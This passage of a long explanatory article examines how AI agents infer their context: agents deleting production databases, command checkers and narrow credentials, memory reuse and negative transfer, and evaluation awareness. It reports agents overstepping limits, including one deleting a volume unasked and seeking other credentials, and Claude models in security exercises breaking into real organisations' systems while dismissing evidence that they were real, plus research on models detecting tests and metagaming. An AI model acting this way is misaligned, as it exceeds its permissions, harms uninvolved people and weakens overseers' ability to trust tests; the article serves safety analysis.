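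Railway's system did nothing to stop the request. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including ones tied to a single project and environment, but conceded that the token creation process had not made the choice obvious. Both are partly right, because Abdelwahab's list includes tokens limited to a project or environment but, apart from a login scheme for third-party apps, nothing limited to one kind of operation. A token restricted to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

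The deletion was also immediate, although volumes deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours. Railway knew about this difference, which an employee explained to another customer in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a deletion on 13 April. A week after the PocketOS incident, Railway announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions requested by software in *Changelog #0288* (2026).

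### The July database reset

In late July a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal website within ten minutes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* gives the date as 28 July, and Antipov gives the fullest retelling. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live Supabase database and let it run commands and repair the schema (the structure of the tables).

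The agent used Prisma, a tool that records changes to a database schema in files called migrations. To work out the schema that a folder of migrations produces, Prisma replays them in a scratch database called the shadow database. According to Prisma's *About the shadow database*, Prisma normally creates and deletes this database itself, but on some cloud services the user has to supply one, which Prisma resets before use. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a schema, and gave the live database's address as the address of the shadow database. Prisma reset all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated migrations folder.

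Antipov reports that the site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and its users and reviews. Two tables vanished completely because the old migrations did not include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

The decisive cue was easier to find than in the PocketOS case. The agent gave the address of the site's main database as the address of the scratch copy, which Prisma's documentation warns against. The database was also full of records, whereas a scratch copy should be empty or disposable. The agent had been working on this database, so it had probably seen both cues, but neither account shows whether it compared them.

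The agent may have known that the database was live and misunderstood what the command would do to it, although Antipov's headline says the agent mistook the database. In that case, being certain of the context would not have helped, because the agent would have expected a harmless comparison. A context library has to predict the effects of each action correctly, as well as identify where the agent takes it.

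People make the same mistake. On Railway's support forum, azarapersi, in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, described personally running the same command against the production database of a live business. bushmasterhtps (2026), in *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, lost about nine months of records the same way in May, but did not say whether a person or an agent ran the command. Railway restored neither database. It had introduced its 48-hour delay days before the May loss, but the delay covers deleted volumes, not tables deleted inside a volume.

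Madden (2026), writing for Prisma, argued in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that such losses are failures of tools more than of agents. The human cases support this for the shadow database. The argument is weaker for PocketOS, whose agent chose to delete something nobody had asked it to delete. It also doesn't fit a case that Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, where the tool did exactly what its name suggests. The model mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

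### Checking a command before it runs

A computer can check some properties of a command without judgement about context. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a tool that examines each command before it takes effect. The tool checks that the syntax is correct, that the program named in the command exists on the machine, and that the program accepts the options given. It collects the valid options from the program's help pages.

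The test set had 9,930 commands for 482 programs. One fifth were valid, and the rest each contained one of four kinds of deliberately introduced error. The checker caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 per cent of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks caught half of the errors with no false alarms. All 198 false alarms came from real options that the checker had failed to find in the help pages. When it stopped judging one ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7.0 per cent and it caught just as many errors. After the checker had read a program's help pages, it typically took less than three milliseconds to check a command.

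In real work, invalid commands are probably much rarer than in this test. Althoubi collected 42 commands from a Claude model, and all were valid. If one command in 100 were invalid, about nine in ten alarms would be false at the 10 per cent false-alarm rate. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking commands that fail the syntax or program check, but only warning about suspicious options.

Refusing when unsure matters more for edits to files. An agent can specify an edit by line number or by quoting the code it wants to replace. When the file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, edits by line number corrupted 99.1 per cent of files without producing an error. Edits by exact quotation never caused this silent corruption, because an edit fails if the quoted code no longer matches the file.

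Althoubi's safer editing program first looks for a single exact match. If there isn't one, it accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90 per cent similar and clearly better than the runner-up. These conditions guard against editing the wrong place when no passage in the file fits or when several do. The program made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51 per cent of edits to single passages in altered files, compared with 98 per cent for a more permissive method.

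These checks would have let both database commands through. The PocketOS deletion request and the Prisma command both had correct syntax and used installed programs with real options. Althoubi acknowledges that the checks cannot catch a valid command with a harmful effect. A deletion request with a volume ID contains no evidence about its target, unlike an edit that quotes the surrounding code. The command that bushmasterhtps posted gave the address as the variable `$DATABASE_URL`, so even a person reading it could not have told which database it would reset.

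One remedy is to make each request describe its target, so that the server can refuse if the description is wrong. For example, a server could require a deletion request to name the environment and the service that uses the volume. Prisma 8, the version Madden presents, does something similar. Each database stores a marker for its current schema version, each migration states the version it starts from, and Prisma refuses to run the migration if the two differ. The marker can't distinguish staging from production when both have the same schema version, as they often do, so Madden overstates the check in writing that it stops a migration aimed at the wrong database. Prisma 8 also removes the reset command and the shadow database, which fixes the July mistake more completely.

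### Exploring before the task begins

An agent can also learn the facts of a particular workspace before it is given a task. *Beyond Manuals and Tasks* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoContext, a system that does this. The paper distinguishes general rules, such as how a database responds to commands, from facts about one instance, such as which server holds the customers' records.

AutoContext fills in a document with a fixed structure, in which anything it hasn't yet observed has the value "Unknown". It then repeats three steps:

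1. A planner looks for unknown entries and for paths it has not tried, and proposes actions that could fill the gaps.
2. An actor carries out those actions and records what happened.
3. An extractor proposes changes to the document and checks each one against the record before accepting it.

In a text-based cooking game with up to 12 rooms, a simple agent using the language model DeepSeek-V3 completed 37 per cent of tasks without the document and 95 per cent with it. With the stronger GPT-4.1, success rose only from 93 to 100 per cent, although the document helped much more when the agent was limited to 50 steps. In a set of simulated households, a DeepSeek agent limited to ten steps improved from 48 to 97 per cent. These limits exclude the exploration, which took about 200 steps in the cooking game and 120 in the households to cover 95 per cent of what there was to find. Exploring first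 is therefore worthwhile if many tasks follow in the same place.

The planner mattered most in the cooking game. Replacing it with random exploration reduced success to 40 per cent, barely better than having no document. The extractor mattered most in the households, because a cruder version filled the document with irrelevant detail.

For the coding agent, the most useful feature may be the "Unknown" value. If the PocketOS agent had kept a list of volumes and their environments, a gap beside that ID would have been a reason to look it up. But the experiments measured success at games, not whether an agent avoided harm. AutoContext explores by replaying earlier actions from the start or restoring a saved state. Neither is possible on a live database, so an agent there would have to explore using only read-only queries. A person must also design the document's structure for each type of environment,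 and a correct entry may become wrong when somebody moves the database.

### Inferring the context or declaring it

AutoContext is part of a line of work aimed at making agents better at finding out where they are. Crane, Abdelwahab and Madden would instead have the platform or the tool limit what an agent can do, so that a wrong inference does little harm.

The best argument for inference is that labels cover only the distinctions somebody thought to make. In the earlier example, a login for test servers would give an agent access to the restored backup and let it run the reset, even though the machine holds a colleague's only copy of some findings. The agent could notice that the label was misleading only by looking at the contents. Many small projects have no useful labels, and Madden concedes that developers often give agents production credentials for convenience.

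Blocking actions also doesn't teach the agent what to do instead. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour. In one study of agents that handle transactions, blocking 94 per cent of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues point out that the result needs replication, but the PocketOS agent behaved similarly when it looked for other credentials after its own did not work.

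That is also an argument for stricter enforcement. PocketOS gave explicit rules to a leading model of the time, and Crane concluded that written instructions only advise a model and cannot restrain it. Madden makes a similar point about warnings. When an older database tool blocked a dangerous command, its error message often named the option that would override the block, and an agent trying to finish its task would use it. The agent has no such option when the server rejects the credential.

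In the expected-loss rule, better inference improves the agent's belief, while a narrow credential reduces the loss if that belief is wrong. With the earlier figures, a reset had an expected loss of about 47, of which production contributed 37. If the agent's login could not delete anything in production, a mistaken reset there would produce only an error message, and the expected loss would fall to about 10 without any change in the agent's belief.

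*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) distinguishes enforcement by sandbox, which limits what an action can reach, from enforcement by approval policy, which determines which actions need confirmation. It reports that the coding agent Codex requires approval for tool calls marked as destructive, and Claude Code, a similar product from Anthropic, never automatically approves certain critical deletions. An approval policy fails if people approve without reading, or if nobody has marked the right commands. Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* describes an earlier safeguard that made agents ask before running `migrate reset`, but the July reset came from `migrate diff`, whose name suggests it changes nothing.

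### Names, files and credentials

Declaring the context helps only if the declaration is hard to get wrong. Any developer, script or earlier agent session can put the word "test" in a connection's name, and nothing checks that the server is a test server. The same is true of a folder name, a comment, a configuration file or a document like AutoContext's. These cues are often right, so they are still evidence. But how often they are wrong depends on people's habits, and someone who wants to trick the agent can falsify them.

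A credential issued by the platform is stronger evidence because the server checks it on every request. Renaming the file that contains it doesn't change what the server will accept. To mislead the agent, somebody would have to misconfigure the server or issue the wrong credential. In the earlier example, the word "test" favoured the test copy over production by 18 to 1. Suppose instead that the agent uses a token issued for test servers, and that a production server would accept it by mistake only once in 10,000 cases. If the server accepts the token, that favours the test server by about 10,000 to 1.

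A credential helps an agent identify its context only if it works in some contexts and not in others. An account-wide token that the server accepts in both staging and production can't show which of them the agent is in. Crane thought of the PocketOS token as one for managing domains, but Railway's server accepted it for everything in the account. Prisma's shadow-database option is also an unreliable label, because entering a database's address there marks the database as disposable, and Prisma acts on this without checking.

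Authenticating a label doesn't guarantee that anything enforces it. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that writes an agent's permissions in one master file and adds a cryptographic stamp, so that anyone with the key can detect a later change. The system then translates the file for seven coding tools, but the paper acknowledges that four of them, including Codex, have little or no means of enforcing permissions set this way. The stamp also can't show that the permissions were sensible when written.

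| Safeguard | Would it have prevented the PocketOS loss? | Would it have prevented the July loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the command is valid | No | No |
| Approval for commands marked destructive | Yes, if the request carried the mark and the person refused | Only if somebody had marked `migrate diff` |
| A token for staging only, or a read-only login | Yes, if the agent could find no wider token | Yes, but it would also have blocked the schema repairs |
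| A 48-hour delay before volumes disappear | Yes, if somebody noticed in time | No, because the tables disappeared inside the database |
| Comparing the target with the known live database | Yes, if the agent then stopped | Yes, if the agent understood the command |

Narrow credentials come closest to preventing both losses without relying on the agent's judgement, so they are the better starting point for consequential actions. They also make inference easier, since the agent can look up what its credential permits and compare that with what it sees. If the credential is for test servers but the tables contain last month's orders, the agent has probably found something like the restored backup. It should then ask who uses the server, even though the platform would allow the action.

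## When should an agent reuse what it learned in an earlier context?

An agent built on a language model usually keeps its context library as text. After a task, the agent or a second model writes down what happened. In a later session, the memory system selects the records that look most relevant and adds them to the agent's input. The model doesn't change, so these records are all the agent carries over from one context to the next.

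### How agents store and find their experience

*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared four common memory formats. A trajectory lists every command the agent ran and the output it got. A workflow keeps only the commands that served a particular goal. A summary describes the task and explains why the attempt succeeded or failed. An insight is a general lesson, such as "test a fix with a few lines of code before submitting it", that mentions no specific files.

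Many agents also have skills, which are written procedures that may come with scripts and templates. According to *SkillScope* (2026), an agent typically reads each skill's name and description, picks one that seems relevant, loads its instructions and then runs any scripts. So when the agent chooses a skill, it may have read only a line or two about where the skill applies.

Most memory systems search by similarity of text. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system then compares the vector u of the current task with the vector v of each record:

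cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The system returns the records with the highest scores (three in Kim and colleagues' experiments). *JEF-Hinter* (Nekoei, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) stores each hint with a short summary of the situation it came from and searches those summaries. This helps match contexts if the summary mentions the features that matter.

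### The same words in different contexts

Suppose someone once asked the coding agent to "reset the database and load the sample data" while it was connected to the test copy. Its record of that session contains the command that deleted every table and a note that the task succeeded. A month later, a developer makes the same request in a session connected to staging. If the system searches by the request, the old record has a similarity of 1, the maximum. The agent then receives a command, labelled as successful, that would delete its colleagues' work.

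*Learning When to Remember* (Iscan, 2026) describes real cases, from work on a Python project, in which an agent recognised a familiar error and confidently applied a stored fix that made things worse. A locked database and an out-of-date migration produced almost the same error logs, but the first problem required closing a leftover connection and the second required running the migration again. Similarly, choosing the wrong virtual environment and setting the wrong search path both led to the same error about the same file.

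### When memory makes an agent worse

Negative transfer occurs when an agent performs worse with a memory than without it. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as negative transfer if the same agent succeeds without the retrieved memories and fails with them. The experiment used 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. For each task, the agent received ten records of successful earlier runs, but the records used an older form of the simulator's commands. The table gives success rates for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

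| What the agent received | 14 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No records | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Full records | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Records cut to about 2,000 tokens | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Full records with the old commands updated | 82.1% | 88.1% |

Shortening the records helped the smaller model very little, so their length was not its main problem. Updating the commands changed only 19 of 877 lines but turned a large loss into a gain. Records that were up to date from the start also helped the smaller model, which reached 79.9 per cent. Li and colleagues' method, MATE, updates commands by fixed rules and lists the conditions under which each action worked. It leaves the agent to judge whether those conditions still hold, so the experiment is much better evidence about outdated commands than about outdated assumptions. An outdated command tends to produce an error,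 but the command that deletes tables is valid on all three databases, so the coding agent would get no such warning.

Kim and colleagues studied transfer between different kinds of programming work. For each of six coding benchmarks, an agent using GPT-5-mini could retrieve memories only from the other five. Insights raised the average score from 52.3 to 56.0 per cent, while full trajectories raised it only to 53.4. Trajectories lowered the agent's score on two benchmarks, from 31.5 to 27.0 per cent on command-line tasks and from 66.7 to 58.3 on machine-learning research. In one case of negative transfer, the agent applied a routine for writing files in the language R to a C++ project. In others, remembered advice about testing led the agent to trust its own superficial checks and miss part of the specification.

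The researchers then tried to improve the choice of memories on three of the benchmarks. An agent without memory scored 58.4 per cent, and one using plain similarity search scored 63.0. Having a language model pick the best three of 20 candidates scored 59.8, and having it rewrite the retrieved memories for the new task scored 60.8. Kim and colleagues suggest that these two methods did no better than similarity search because it is hard to predict at the start of a long task what knowledge the agent will need. But the differences are small. On two of the benchmarks, with 100 tasks each, similarity search beat the model's picks by one task and by four. The model also had to pick three memories every time, so the experiment didn't test whether it could have done better by sometimes picking none.

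*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines where in the process skills fail. It compares 528 sets of three runs on the same task: one without memory, one with a workflow, and one with a skill distilled from the same earlier runs. Agents succeeded in 59.1 per cent of runs without memory, 55.9 per cent with a workflow and 61.9 per cent with a skill. Agents with workflows ran out of time in 10.6 per cent of runs, compared with 1.7 per cent without memory, probably because the workflows contained many irrelevant steps. Skills almost eliminated failures in setting up the environment, which fell from 5.3 to 0.2 per cent. But finding the right skill isn't enough, because in 10.0 per cent of runs with a skill, the agent ignored its guidance or applied it wrongly, for example by missing a condition.

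Finding the right skill was a separate problem. When the other skills in a library resembled the right one, similarity search ranked a correct skill first in 70.5 per cent of cases with five skills and 53.4 per cent with 100. With dissimilar skills, the rate fell only from 96.6 to 93.2 per cent, so resemblance mattered more than library size. When the agent ran tasks, the share of the skills it used that were correct fell from 29.6 to 3.3 per cent as the library grew, but task success hardly changed. Related skills can still help, and an agent can often recover from a poor one. This is less reassuring for a reset, where the agent can't recover from following the wrong procedure even once.

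Other results also vary with the setting. *Learning How to Remember* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that full trajectories raised a small model's success on familiar types of ALFWorld task from 55 to 67 per cent but lowered its average reward in a science simulator from 19.2 to 17.6. In *XferAgent* (2026), every competing memory method did worse than no memory on a set of question-answering tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, although the paper's own method did better.

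### Storing the conditions

One remedy is to record when a memory applies as well as what to do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) includes these conditions in its definition of a skill, along with instructions and resources. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) use them to settle conflicts between memories. Their system runs eight attempts at each task, compares the successful and failed ones, and writes a lesson that includes when to use it. If the lesson overlaps or conflicts with an existing one, the system spells out when the new lesson applies and deletes the old one if it is no longer needed.

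The researchers tested this on a long sequence of coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. After 400 tasks, the system solved 82 per cent of a fixed set of 50 new tasks, while a version that only added lessons and never deleted any solved 66 per cent. Two other memory systems helped at first but eventually did worse than an agent without memory. How a system revises its memories matters too. On a set of web tasks, a version that could freely edit and merge old lessons succeeded 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.9 per cent for the full system and 64.2 per cent for an agent without memory.

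A success label can also be misleading, as when an agent wipes a restored backup and sees no error. The web benchmark accepted 7,937 attempts as correct, but Song and colleagues' system classified 412 of them as having succeeded for the wrong reasons. In many of these, the expected answer was "not available" and the agent had stopped without answering.

Conditions can also separate memories that look alike. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent that retrieved a procedure for a task that resembled its own but had the opposite goal. The agent followed the procedure exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, on a task that an agent without memory could solve. Contrasting memories were then linked, so that retrieving one also brought up a warning about the other. This raised the average score in that simulator from 78.7 to 89.8 when people placed the links and to 96.7 when a rule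 placed them.

Some conditions for reuse are simple enough for a program to check. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) rejects a memory before ranking if it comes from another code repository, has expired or has a newer replacement. The paper does not compare this method with similarity search alone, so the filter's benefit is unknown. A similar filter could keep any record from the test copy out of a session connected to staging.

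### Checking a memory by probing

A condition that was true when the agent stored a memory may no longer hold. In *Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a second agent gets read-only access to the environment after each task. It proposes a memory, tests it with a few queries, and then saves, narrows or discards it. It can also recheck older memories. In the main test, an agent answered 40 questions about a database whose structure changed without warning halfway through. It answered 39 per cent correctly without memory, 70 per cent with ordinary memory and 73 per cent with checked memory.

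The last two figures have margins of error of 16 and 5 points, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Without the checks, the ordinary memory kept the name of a field that no longer existed. Checking a memory after a task can't detect a change made between the check and the memory's next use. If someone turns the test copy into a production server overnight, the agent will find out only if it checks again in the morning.

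AMV-Guard, a system by Wang and colleagues, checks memories just before an action. It separates memories that are only relevant to the task from those the action depends on, and from those that, if wrong, would change how much harm the action does. For the reset, the last group includes the note that this server is disposable, but not a note about the format of the sample data. Similarity search may return both notes, but only the first needs checking before the agent deletes anything. In their tests, AMV-Guard allowed 44 per cent of proposed actions, including every safe one.

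### Grouping memories by environment

The system in *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups trajectories with similar workflows, even from different environments, and distils a general skill from each group. For a new task, it retrieves full trajectories only from the same environment, along with the skills from their groups. This lets the agent learn a general procedure from one environment without copying commands that don't work in another.

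Across ten environments, including household tasks, online shopping and data analysis, using trajectories and skills together raised GPT-4o-mini's average score from 28.8 without memory to 44.1, compared with 41.9 for the best rival method. Trajectories alone gave 42.8 and skills alone 37.6, so most of the gain came from examples in the right environment. In new settings, skills accounted for more of the gain. On airline-booking tasks, skills alone raised the score from 0.32 to 0.38, and adding trajectories did not change it.

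Grouping did not prevent all negative transfer. On web browsing, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 34.1 with LifeMem and 48.1 without memory. The method also depends on identifying the agent's environment, and the environments it separates are as different as a web shop and a simulated kitchen. The coding agent's three databases could easily count as one environment, in which case LifeMem would mix their records.

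### Retrieving nothing

If no record applies, the system should be able to return none. *CAVE-Mem* (2026) does this when a memory is relevant but its conditions don't hold, and falls back on the answer it would have given without the memory. Song and colleagues measured how often different methods made the right choice on 752 queries from web tasks, 363 of which had a matching memory.

| How the system chose a memory | Found a match when there was one | Returned nothing when there was none |
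|---|---|---|
| Most similar record | 59.8% | 0.0% |
| Most similar record, with a threshold of 0.65 | 33.3% | 72.2% |
| Most similar record, with a threshold of 0.75 | 7.4% | 99.5% |
| A language model's choice from the five most similar | 75.2% | 62.0% |

A similarity threshold rejected many good memories as well as bad ones. The language model did much better, partly because the right record was often among the top five but not first. But it still supplied a memory for about 148 of the queries that had no match. It found a match for 273 others, so at most 65 per cent of the queries that received a memory got a matching one. Song and colleagues counted a memory as a match if it came from a task with the same template, so some of the non-matching memories may still have been useful.

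Iscan's system treats using no memory as an ordinary choice. It earns 2 points for a fix that proves correct and loses 4 for a wrong memory, so counting only these scores, it should use a memory only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be right. In a small replay of recorded cases, the system succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time and never supplied a wrong memory. Stored labels determined what counted as success, so the test doesn't show how a working agent would perform.

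### Similarity scores and beliefs

A belief is a probability, but a similarity score only measures how closely a record matches the search text. Suppose the best record from the test copy scores 0.84 and the best from staging scores 0.82. Dividing each score by their total gives 0.51 and 0.49, but these aren't the probabilities that the agent is in each place. The scores would be the same if the agent had just confirmed that it was on staging, unless the search text included that fact. Iscan's system uses the gap between the top two scores as a sign of ambiguity but doesn't treat the scores as probabilities. Three retrieved records from the test copy also aren't three pieces of evidence that the agent is there now, because they may all appear just because it has worked there so often.

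Similarity search always returns a best match, even when nothing fits, and a belief that covers only known contexts has the same weakness. But a belief also lets the agent calculate the expected loss of following a record from memory, as it would for any other action. The agent can use similarity to find a few candidate records and then do this calculation for each one.

With the earlier figures, if the agent follows the record and deletes every table, its expected loss is about 47, even if the record's similarity is 1. If it instead follows a record of counting the rows first, its expected loss is almost zero on any of the three databases, so it can do this at once and may learn where it is. Kim and colleagues' results fit this distinction, since the insights that transferred best were mostly about how to inspect, edit and test safely.

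To make the calculation, the agent needs to know what a remembered action would do in other contexts. Bayesian Policy Reuse stores how each policy performs on every type of task, but a typical memory records only what happened in one context. The coding agent could at least store the server's verified identity with each command and mark the effect on other servers as "Unknown", as AutoContext does for facts it hasn't observed. If the agent retrieved the reset command on staging, the "Unknown" mark would give it a reason to check before running the command.

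## Can language models tell a test from the real world, and do they act on it?

Developers test language models in practice environments before releasing them, so an agent may have to work out whether the system it is working on is a copy or the original. Testing and real use count as different contexts because the difference lasts for the whole task and changes the effects of the agent's actions. Researchers call a model's ability to tell them apart evaluation awareness.

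An agent that mistakes the real world for a test can harm people who never agreed to take part. The opposite mistake only makes the agent needlessly cautious, for example by leading it to leave a practice target alone. Suppose needless caution has a loss of 1 and harming a real company has a loss of 1,000. To minimise expected loss, the agent should go ahead only if the chance that the company is real is below about 1 in 1,000.

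### Asking the model

The most direct way to measure whether a model can recognise a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from one. In 2025, Needham and colleagues built the first benchmark for this, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The highest AUROC among the nine models they tested was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' transcripts, where guessing would give 0.5.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. A judge model answers up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether a user needs the output or an evaluator will score it. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. Questions that work well for one model can fail for another, so the researchers used a fifth of the data to choose the best set for each judge. The 12 judges had AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89, and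 the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

The benchmark also corrects for a confound. Collections of real transcripts usually come from many models, so a judge may be reacting to a model's writing style rather than to signs of a test. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's transcripts from real use. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. The effect remained after the judge rewrote the last few messages.

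The correction groups real transcripts by the family of the model that wrote them and by type, chat or agentic. It then measures how many standard deviations each score lies from its group's average and converts the result to the scale of the judge's own family. The final score gives the original score a weight of 90 per cent and the adjusted score 10 per cent, because some groups are too small to support a stronger correction. In six models, this brought the AUROC closer to the figure for transcripts from the judge's own family alone. The range of 0.76 to 0.89 was calculated without this correction, so small differences between judges within it mean little.

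Ordinary tests can be much easier to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 5.38 per cent of the transcripts from real use as tests, compared with 98.9 to 100 per cent of those from traditional tests, depending on the kind of test. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`.

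An error rate of 5.38 per cent is still far too high for an agent that becomes less careful whenever it suspects a test. If one session in 1,000 were a test, about 98 per cent of the sessions the model labelled as tests would be real, for the same reason that most alarms about rare new contexts are false.

In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026), models still gave a 15 to 55 per cent probability of a test even when their instructions said they were deployed. Text in the style of an AI researcher raised the probability by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with ordinary writing. Versions of the models that reason before answering also suspected tests more often, by 9 to 31 points. The models were in an experiment, so they had good reason to doubt the instruction. Anyone can write "you are deployed" in a prompt, so it is weak evidence,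 like the word "test" in a database connection's name.

Asking a model whether it is being tested may also skew the measurement, because the question itself may make the model suspect a test. AUROC corrects for this only if suspicion rises equally for tests and real use. A model might also answer dishonestly, which Li and colleagues did not check.

### Reading its reasoning and activations

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it during a task, so researchers also read the reasoning that models write before they act. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in a test in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples from alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception, and in 0.018 per cent of samples from real use. They also looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the oversight process works, and found it in 62 to 76 per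 cent of samples from alignment tests and 0.12 per cent of those from real use.

A model may recognise signs of a test without mentioning them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open-weight models wrote with their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They used 16 pairs of prompts, one in each pair about talking to a real user and the other about talking to an evaluator, to find the direction in which the activations differed, then measured how far other prompts lay along it. In every model, at least one layer separated test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7, but at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of awareness.

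The two measures were at most weakly correlated across individual prompts. The strongest correlation in any model was below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction. But when the researchers pushed the activations of four models towards the "evaluator" side, at least three of them wrote about being in a test more often. So the signal can influence what a model writes, though it rarely does so by itself. The signal may also partly reflect subject matter, because the test questions came from a benchmark about honesty and the real conversations came from a chat service.

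Anthropic uses activations in its own audits, where an investigator looks for signs that awareness of a test shaped one of the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the behaviour got better or worse.

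### Real systems that looked like a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes the more dangerous error, mistaking the real world for a test. A review of 141,006 evaluation runs found six, making up three incidents, in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they must break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open.

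The three models met evidence that their surroundings were real, and each responded differently.

| Model | What it concluded | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but probably part of the exercise | Continued in all four of its runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet might be real, but was more likely a simulation | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems |
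| An internal research model | The internet was a replica; much later, that one target was a real company | Broke into an outside system, then stopped |

Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was allowed. This was still a wrong match, because a context includes what is permitted as well as what is real.

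Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. The year was correct, but the model's idea of the present was probably out of date, which made the year look fake.

The research model investigated most carefully. It ran a series of checks and wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning before wrongly concluding that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet.

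Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, found later in transcripts that the first review had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times, and in the meantime broke into an outside system that it mistook for part of the exercise. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other incident of similar severity.

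### Was the set-up or the model at fault?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models were told something false about their surroundings and given no limits on where to look for the flag. Such exercises also often include realistic details, so those details are not clear evidence that a target is real.

That argument explains why a model might start out strongly believing it is in a simulation, but not why the belief survived so much contrary evidence. Suppose the prompt leaves a 1 per cent chance that the internet is real, and the model then sees ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the internet is real rise from 1:99 to about 10:1. A model that explains away each sign separately doesn't account for their combined weight.

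By 31 August, Anthropic blamed both the set-up and the models, which it suspected of motivated reasoning and recklessness (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In the September assessment, it wrote that it should not have relied only on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about what they believed.

Researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own. The copies attributed 79 per cent of the results to real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for only 1 per cent of its actions. It had described the results as part of the simulation for 72 per cent, and for the rest it did not say which they were. The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the copies had not read the false statement about internet access. But the model clearly had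 the knowledge to read the evidence correctly.

In another experiment, researchers edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs of a real system such as genuine-looking certificates, and then let the model continue. With these signs, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. Yet it went on acting outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays, with or without the added signs. It always dropped its original route only when a line in the output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those replays it still looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan.

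The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring after similar tests. When researchers replayed the moment when the model recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. This seems to weaken the suggestion Anthropic cautiously made in July that more advanced models might respond better.

The set-up still mattered. When researchers gave the research model a permitted way to abandon a broken task, the model used it in every replay within four turns of losing its target. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. The faulty set-up explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they carried on once they had strong evidence that the systems were real. An accidental connection can't explain a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government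 body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

### Mistake or rationalisation?

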